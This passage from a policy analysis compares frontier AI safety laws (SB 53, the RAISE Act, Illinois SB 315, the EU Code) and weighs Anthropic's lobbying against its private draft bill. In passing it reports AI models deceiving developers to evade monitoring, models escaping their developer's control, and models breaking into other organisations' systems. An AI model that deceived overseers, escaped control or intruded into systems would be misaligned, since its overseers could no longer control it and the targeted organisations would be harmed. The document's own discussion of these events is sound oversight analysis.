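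In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois and California's SB 53 both require the same kind of anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's rules. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

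New York does the most to meet Anthropic's request for rules that regulators can update. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting and publication requirements. California needs a new statute to change developers' duties.

A company that trained a frontier model with investors' money but sold very little would fall below the revenue threshold and avoid the main duties. In all three states it would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large developers. Anthropic's example threshold of $1 billion in research spending would have brought such a company within the main duties.

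### Which of Anthropic's three requirements became law

In the October post, Anthropic asked for transparency, incentives to make safety policies effective, and simple rules focused on catastrophic risk.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish policies and test results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; much goes only to the AI Office |
| Verify what companies publish | Weakly | Weakly | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, through the AI Office |
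| Give companies a reason to have an effective policy | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Partly |
| Keep the rules simple and focused | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Less so |

The difference between the state laws and the Code is clearest in the case of Brook, the imaginary developer with the one-page safety policy. SB 53 lists ten topics that a policy must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights and the risks from models the company uses internally. Brook would have to write more than a page, but perhaps not much more. Under "safeguards", it could say that it applies measures appropriate to its test results. That would describe its approach, and SB 53 sets no standard for how good the approach must be.

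An earlier version of SB 53 would have made this harder, because it required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". New York's act still requires a detailed description. A regulator there could reasonably reject Brook's sentence about appropriate measures, though Brook could comply by describing weak measures in detail.

Under the EU Code, Brook would have to define risk levels, justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and outline the safeguards for each level. It would also have to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. If a new model's risk was unacceptable, Brook would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Its policy as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could compare it with the policy of Alder, Brook's more careful competitor.

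That resembles an option in the October post, in which officials compare companies' policies and hold to account any company obviously below best practice. Brook would still choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, but would have to defend them to a regulator. The drawback is a much longer set of rules, though Anthropic still supported the Code. Under the Code, developers should run lighter tests throughout a model's life, write scenarios for each systemic risk, gather evidence from several kinds of source and monitor the model after release.

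### Incidents that nobody has to report

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that timely reports would keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers few of the events that would give warning of those risks. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They must report the theft of model weights, or the loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

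If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California until somebody was hurt. This was partly deliberate, since a late amendment limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. New York and Illinois define incidents the same way, so their shorter 72-hour deadline applies to the same small set of events.

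Under this definition, SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the intrusions it disclosed in summer 2026, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and there was no sign that anyone was injured. The public learned of the intrusions because Anthropic chose to publish them. The escape of OpenAI's models in July is harder to classify. It would count if the models deceived OpenAI to get past its controls and in doing so showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

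The definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but it does not clearly cover one that helps a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack. Such help was a large part of the worry about Claude Mythos Preview.

### Enforcing a company's own policy

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published policy and also forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Alder, with its forty-page policy, could break these rules in several ways.

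| What Alder does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publishes the result of a test it never ran | Unlawful false statement |
| Finishes a promised test three days late | Breach of its own policy, though probably a minor one |
| Says a model's risk is low and turns out to be wrong | Lawful if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Promises "appropriate" safeguards and installs weak ones | Hard to prove a breach |
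| Raises a capability threshold just before a release | Lawful if it publishes the new policy and its reasons within 30 days |

The good-faith exception matters most in the grey zone that Karnofsky described, where a company's tests are inconclusive. Both an honest company and one that had avoided looking too closely could call the risk low. To win a case against the second company, the state would need evidence of what the company's staff knew or should have known. Internal messages or a whistleblower might provide that, but the published documents probably would not.

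Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, not competitors, customers or people injured by the model. SB 53 does let employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. It also leaves other legal claims intact. Alder might worry more about an ordinary negligence suit than about the fine, because victims of an accident could use its published policy as evidence of the precautions it thought necessary.

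The fine is small for the companies it covers. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation, about every ten minutes. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover under the EU's AI Act would be $1.5 billion for the same company. A prosecutor could allege several violations at once, but it would take 1,500 at the maximum penalty to match that. State fines probably work mainly by creating a public finding that a company lied or broke its word. That could matter to customers, investors and staff, but it matters least to a company with little reputation for safety.

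The rule on changing a policy is also lenient. Alder can change its policy without permission or advance notice. Because it has 30 days to publish a revision, it might release a model under a policy that the public has not seen. An attorney general could argue that the old policy still applied until the new one was published, but SB 53 does not settle the point. Alder must explain the change, which is more than the October post asked for, but it does not have to show that the new policy is as safe as the old one.

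A signatory to the EU Code must record how and why each version changed and give the AI Office access to the full text within five business days. The new version must be at least state-of-the-art. Alder could still weaken the safeguards for a threshold, but it would risk falling below other companies' standards.

### Anthropic's two policies

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other legal requirements, although it could have submitted the RSP as its official policy. It said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and describe what it believed best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

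Separating the documents serves a reasonable purpose because it lets Anthropic keep firm duties in one and aspirations in the other. If a state could fine Anthropic for missing any goal in the RSP, the company's lawyers would have a reason to remove the ambitious ones. But readers must work out which promises are enforceable, and many people had already misunderstood how binding the RSP was when it was Anthropic's only policy of this kind.

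Anthropic's RSP and its Frontier Compliance Framework soon diverged. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of the RSP, released in February 2026, no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain why, and they guessed that the company now thought these risks unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. The Frontier Compliance Framework, as Anthropic had described it two months earlier, covered all of them. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks, so Anthropic has to address them in its legal framework whatever it decides about the RSP. This is a fairly clear example of the law keeping something in a company's published policy, although it does not show that Anthropic tests for these risks more thoroughly than it otherwise would.

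Anthropic had claimed that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. The same RSP update dropped the company's promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic explained the change at length. It might have explained the change without any law, since it had published reasons for earlier revisions. If the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have dropped it under SB 53, but would have had to explain why within 30 days.

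SB 53 may still cover the RSP in some ways, even though Anthropic keeps it separate from its compliance framework. The law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including in the RSP and Anthropic's Risk Reports. SB 53 also defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit that definition. A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic has two frameworks and must follow both, although Anthropic would reply that it had clearly identified the one it adopted to comply with the law.

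Developers can also publish documents in a form that is hard to use. An early reader of the compliance framework found that Anthropic's website displayed it as page images, which the reader could not copy or download in the usual way. Anyone can read such a document, but it is harder to search, quote or compare with the next version. From 2028 Illinois will require developers to publish the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, but it has no such rule for the policies themselves.

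### What Illinois's audits add

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

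The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any serious lapses and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also state whether the senior staff responsible for the policy have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

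Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That is partly true, since an auditor could discover that Alder never ran a test, ran it late or left out an embarrassing result. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor may have to examine whether Alder had good grounds for saying a model's risk was low.

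But the auditor checks a company against SB 315 and the company's own policy, and neither requires strong safeguards. Brook could receive a clean report for keeping its few modest promises, while Alder's report listed three late tests and a missed deadline. A careless reader might conclude that Brook was safer. The audit could then give Alder another reason to promise less, unless readers also compared the two companies' promises.

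The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. There may also be few auditors to choose from. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic considered wider outside review of its Risk Reports infeasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. They replied that a commitment to hire such organisations would help to create them. Illinois has now committed every large developer to hiring auditors, starting in 2028, which leaves time for auditors to emerge.

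Legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, the local news site Rewind 93.5 reported. The amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 and made clear that private citizens could not sue.

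A developer that refuses an audit faces the same maximum fines as for other violations, $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Paying the fine might cost the largest companies less than an unfavourable report. But refusing would be an odd choice, because it would also attract attention.

Illinois's SB 315 could also affect what other governments do. It will let developers comply by following a federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal disclosure law without audits would leave the Illinois duty in place unless Congress overrides the state law.

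### What has changed so far

Only SB 53 and the EU rules were in force by December 2026, and it is hard to isolate what either has changed. According to SB 53, the major developers had already made safety policies an industry practice. Williams and Freund describe those policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe, so much of the influence ran from the companies to the legislatures.

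The clearest new activity is reporting that the public cannot see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries could be valuable because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. They are exempt from the state's open-records law.

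Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports shortly after this duty took effect. Williams and Freund found the reports' content broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to tell regulators. The law may have reduced the extra work of producing the reports, since Anthropic had to do much of the analysis anyway. But the company gave other reasons for publishing them, which SB 53 did not require it to do.

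Incident reports are confidential too. Annual summaries will combine the reports and remove company names. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A summary with no incidents could mean that developers were careful or lucky, that they failed to report something, or that nothing met the narrow definition of an incident. A lack of lawsuits would be just as ambiguous, because an attorney general without an auditor's report may never hear of a breach.

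Researchers can score the published policies against a checklist, but they can learn little from the scores about why the policies changed. Suppose that twelve companies' policies averaged 30 points out of 100 in mid-2025 and 45 a year later. SB 53 might explain the rise, but so might the EU Code, which appeared at about the same time, more dangerous models, or companies copying one another. Some companies may also have read the checklist and added the missing paragraphs. A comparison with companies outside the law can't help much either, since there are few frontier developers and the law covers most of them.

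A better test would compare the topics that SB 53 names with those it does not. If many companies added sections on the internal use of models just before January 2026, while their treatment of unlisted topics stayed the same, the law would be the most likely explanation. The difference between Anthropic's two policies is a small piece of evidence of this kind. Even then, researchers would know only that the documents had changed. To find out whether a company had improved its tests or safeguards, they would need access to its records from before and after the law took effect.

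The main benefit Anthropic claimed for SB 53 is especially hard to observe. Anthropic argued that competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a legal duty would prevent this. If it is right, the law works whenever a company keeps publishing when it would otherwise have stopped, but outsiders may never know that it would have stopped. Large developers covered by SB 53 can still weaken their policies, as Williams and Freund feared some would after Anthropic revised the RSP. But they can no longer withdraw them, and they must give reasons for any material change.

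### A duty to have a policy, but not a demanding one

The three state laws fit Karnofsky's observation that governments have required companies to have safety policies but have not required the safeguards to be demanding. The EU Code goes further by requiring state-of-the-art policies and acceptable levels of risk, but each company proposes what level is acceptable, and signing the Code is voluntary.

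In the October post's terms, legislatures adopted transparency and largely left out incentives. California's legislature seems to have understood this, since it wrote in SB 53 that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". SB 53 creates no general duty to take such care.

This fits Karnofsky's view that governments most readily require what companies already do. The leading developers could comply with SB 53 with few changes, and Anthropic promoted the law by describing its requirements as practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. An effective incentive would have to change what some company does, so it would meet more resistance.

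Larger fines alone would not fill the gap. If California raised the penalty for breaking a company's own policy to $1 billion, Alder would have a strong reason to keep its promises, but an even stronger one to remove any it might not be able to keep. Brook, which has made almost no promises, could ignore the change. A high penalty improves safeguards only if the law also sets minimum requirements for the policy, as the EU Code tries to do. Larger fines for false statements have less of this drawback, because both companies must publish their test results and neither can avoid the risk by promising less.

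Laws like SB 53 could be useful as a first step, as Anthropic suggested, if legislators use what companies disclose to write the next law. They could compare the published policies, see that Brook's was much weaker than Alder's, and set a minimum based on what Alder had shown to be possible. This is plausible, and the audits required by Illinois's SB 315 should eventually make the comparison more reliable, but it takes time. The first audits will come more than three years after Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, and by 2026 Anthropic was saying that transparency alone was not enough to protect against the most serious risks.

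California has not yet set up a process for making that comparison. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether SB 53 still covers the right models and developers, but it does not have to assess whether those developers' safeguards are adequate.

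## Has Anthropic pressed for rules that would bind it?

Since October 2024, Anthropic has publicly asked for increasingly strict rules. By November 2026 it wanted the government to be able to stop any developer, including Anthropic, from training a dangerous model. But in October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to lawmakers. The draft was weaker than the company's public proposals, and several of the differences would have made it harder for officials to stop a model.

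### What each motive predicts

If Anthropic was sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, it should have supported rules that burdened it, and kept supporting them as they came closer to becoming law. What it told legislators in private should match what it published. It should also have welcomed stronger bills written by others.

If Anthropic were acting out of commercial self-interest, we would expect it to support rules that it already followed or that would hurt its rivals more than itself. It would argue boldly for regulation in essays, which have no legal force, but be cautious about the wording of bills. It would also want a mild federal law to replace stricter state laws.

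The strictness of a proposal is, by itself, weak evidence of motive. A leading company might welcome a strict law that slows everyone and preserves its lead, and a sincere company might oppose a strict law that it expected to fail.

The claim that Anthropic has mixed motives can explain almost any record, so it needs to be more specific to be worth testing. One plausible version is that Anthropic accepts duties that apply to all frontier developers but resists giving officials powers they could use against it in particular.

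### The fight over state laws in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, without passing federal rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed this in June and called for a national transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that ten years was far too long given how fast the technology was changing, and that the freeze could leave no regulator actively overseeing AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze from its budget bill.

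The freeze would have spared Anthropic from SB 53 and every similar law, so opposing it is evidence of the company's sincerity. Opposing it also put Anthropic at odds with an administration that could harm the company. But complying with the state laws it was defending took Anthropic little extra work, because it already did most of what they came to require.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. The October 2024 post, however, did not say how strong the federal law had to be. Anthropic set out a demanding condition in June 2026, but four months later its own draft bill did not meet it.

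### Political spending

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. An opposing political network, Leading the Future, wanted lighter rules and had raised more than $100 million, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for two further proposals, on testing frontier models and on job losses.

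Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public that November, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The gift was about one four-thousandth of that amount. Companies with purely commercial aims also spend such sums on politics, so the gift is better evidence of which side Anthropic was on than of its motives.

### The Advanced AI Framework

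On 10 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, its most detailed proposal for a law. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Congress, and it went well beyond the executive order Trump had issued the week before, which created only a voluntary process. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) presented mandatory testing as the main difference.

The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The spending test would also cover companies whose revenue is too low for SB 53's main duties to apply. A government agency would review these criteria every year and might eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models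 can do.

Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. The list again includes cyberattacks, which Anthropic had left out of its July 2025 outline, but no longer includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which appeared in the October 2024 post.

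Each developer would publish a safety policy, a system card for each significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. The public version of the report would have to let a reader reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the company's information. That is a much higher standard than SB 53's. Brook, the imaginary developer with the one-page policy, could not meet it by stating that management considers the risk acceptable.

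Anthropic now asked for more than it had accepted in 2024 on several points. It had wanted SB 1047 to protect only a developer's own employees as whistleblowers, but the framework protects contractors too. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue, so they could far exceed the few million dollars that state laws allow. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which SB 53 does not require. Anthropic still wanted fifteen days to report an incident, though New York and Illinois had settled on 72 hours.

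Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review, noting any disagreement with the report's main claims. Anthropic recognised that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high. It also suggested that a common fund might pay for the evaluators' work.

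The agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. Possible remedies included fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

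Anthropic also proposed limits on the agency's powers. Congress could require the agency to go to court for each remedy instead of imposing it directly, require it to treat equally capable models the same way, and give developers a fast appeal. Congress could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

That last restriction would make the evaluator very important. Suppose Brook's evaluator reports that its new model could give serious help to a bioterrorist. The agency could then stop Brook from releasing anything more until the company had dealt with the problem. No American law in force in 2026 clearly provided that power. But if a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly decides that the model is safe, the agency can do nothing, even if its own scientists disagree.

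The framework was also more tentative than the essay Amodei published with it. He wrote that the release of unsafe frontier models should be "blocked or reversed". The framework offered legislators options and suggested they could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later. Legislators could therefore follow Anthropic's advice and still pass a fairly weak law.

### The prediction of August 2024

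In his letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, once the industry had settled on best practice. He asked for binding regulation 22 months later, close to the low end of that range.

His reason had changed, however. In 2024 he was waiting for people to learn which safeguards worked. In June 2026 he argued that the risks had arrived, and cited Claude Mythos Preview as proof. But the best practice that was supposed to guide the rules was still far from complete. In its framework, Anthropic describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline and says that a mature set of independent evaluators "does not yet exist".

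Anthropic's proposal leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, as the October post did, but lets outsiders judge whether the result is safe enough. In the terms of the August letter, this is regulation that is binding but not very prescriptive. Amodei added that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems began to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

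He also changed his position as the alternative to a law was becoming less attractive. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria (ARI, 2026). By then, Google and OpenAI had also published proposals for federal legislation. Every frontier developer now had a commercial reason to want a law specifying when the government could block a model. Anthropic had published its framework two days before the government halted Fable 5, so the halt cannot explain the framework, though it may well explain some of what came next.

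### The leaked draft bill

Politico obtained the draft bill and published it on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill and the framework differ in important ways.

| | June framework | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
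| Choosing evaluators | Suggests licensing, official ratings and random assignment | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Paying evaluators | Suggests a common fund | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
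| Who decides | Several options, including the courts | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department |
| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Later changes | An agency reviews who is covered and may update guidance | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

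Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) centres on two figures, $1 billion and 50 people, which come from California law. That law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft instead used them to decide when the government could stop a model, and also required the risk to be imminent.

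Biological weapons show why the word "imminent" matters. Suppose tests find that a new model greatly helps a science student make a dangerous virus. Nobody knows of anyone planning an attack, and one might take a year to prepare. The risk is foreseeable and very large, but the Commerce Department might struggle to convince a judge that it is imminent. The power to block a model could therefore have been weakest against the danger Anthropic had warned about for longest. It would have been weaker still where a developer's own tests were inconclusive.

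### Critics of the draft

Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) had introduced in July. He judged Anthropic's version much weaker. He quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who expected auditors without licences or standards to compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome.

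Hashim's larger complaint was that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The court would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047's powers in 2024, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

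Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The two bills treated existing state safety laws similarly. But Anthropic's draft would have overridden those laws and given the Commerce Department no power to write new standards, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. That was an odd choice for a company that had argued since 2024 that Congress was too slow and that rules needed to adapt.

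The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to making the government ask a court before taking down a model. He thought it should be able to act immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI accidents would be impossible to undo. He acknowledged that officials could abuse this power, but they had already used a cruder version of it against Fable 5, and he thought a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be much better.

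### Anthropic's defence

In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino said that the draft put the framework into legislative language and that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices at their request. The draft did not include everything the company wanted. Some of Amodei's recent ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

Cimino defended court approval as a balance. He argued that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but that a power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, which is close to the procedure he himself wanted. If so, Cimino's comparison supports a faster power than the one in the draft.

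Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers unchanged. It would therefore have offered little protection against what happened in June, because the Commerce Department could still have sent the same letter. But Stanciuc said the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's account.

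His best argument was that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law unless it limits regulation somewhere else, and that pre-emption is the obvious thing to offer them. But the FRONTIER Act already had a sponsor from each party and was stronger in the ways that mattered most to critics. Mowshowitz accepted that nobody circulates their ideal law as a draft bill, but concluded that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he found unacceptable.

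Anthropic promised to revise the text. Cimino conceded that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and said a new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He was less specific about the blocking power. He agreed, though, that the power must not be so hard to use that nobody ever uses it, and that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds.

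In a December reply to a critic on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that its pre-emption terms were too broad. He called these mistakes of execution and denied that the company had retreated from strict regulation. He said Anthropic had always pushed for the strongest rules that seemed politically achievable, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had attacked it for this.

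### The November principles

By then Amodei had new demands, which he published on 30 November as five principles for a federal law. They built on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he had argued in September that developers needed to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
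2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. The government could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

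The fourth principle aims to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. The fifth closely resembles Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready, which it withdrew from its RSP in February. It said then that it could not keep the risks low unless its competitors did the same, and it was now asking the state to make everyone do so. The request is consistent with that reasoning, but it also suits a company in Anthropic's position, because a limit on everyone would put it at less of a disadvantage than one it observed alone.

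Amodei's position on state law was the opposite of the leaked draft's. He wrote that any federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also argued that companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying the law should not protect them from being sued. Mowshowitz, who had been very critical in October, agreed with him on both federal law and liability.

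Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports much of the list but wants more. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models, because nobody can yet assess a model's risk well enough to avoid endless disputes. But he would rather the government made those decisions than the companies.

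### What Anthropic did without a law

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic delayed its next model from November to January, paused general releases, and moved more than 100 additional staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of the most senior people in its capabilities work. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators.

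After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company had announced a few weeks earlier that AI was dramatically speeding up its research, so even a short wait slows that work somewhat. The wait is still less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require.

Lifland's group estimated how much these steps would slow the field down.

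| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 until it automates nearly all office work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in the first row shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. All the estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considered the 14-day wait almost laughably inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful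 AI, which would bring the total wait to 84 days.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the delay, to $98.85, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. Shareholders may have thought the delay would cost little or that safety was good for the company's reputation, or they may have bought for unrelated reasons. Whatever their reasons, the rise makes it hard to describe the delay as a large financial sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check how much it gave up.

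### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress early that month. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike Anthropic's leaked draft, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Compared with Anthropic's public requests |
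|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Weaker than the November principles |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Close to Amodei's comparison with aircraft, but stricter than the June framework |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others | Close to the November principles, but probably stricter on liability |

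The difference over liability could matter a lot to Anthropic. If a company took sensible precautions but its model still broke into a hospital's computers, the company might not have to pay damages under the reasonable-care standard that Amodei prefers, but it might under the SAFE AI Act. Such a break-in was no longer a remote possibility, because models from several developers, including Anthropic, had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

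Even under the strongest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, most measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress enacted it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, almost four years after Anthropic urged governments to act within 18 months.

Amodei said in his December reply that Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fit his five principles, or seek changes to bills that did not. 凤凰网科技 also reports that he expected the next few months to be busy for AI legislation and planned to be closely involved.

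### What it cost Anthropic

| What Anthropic did | Cost to Anthropic | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the freeze on state laws | Goodwill in Washington, and a chance to avoid state rules | Sincere concern |
| Supported state transparency laws | Very little | Either motive |
| Gave $20 million to a political group | Small for its size | Either motive |
| Published the June framework and November principles | Nothing until Congress acts, then possibly a great deal | Either motive |
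| Circulated the draft bill | Nothing, and it could have made a future law cheaper | Self-interest, or distrust of the government |
| Delayed training, paused releases and moved staff | Some time, sales and research capacity | Sincere concern, though reputation may have helped |

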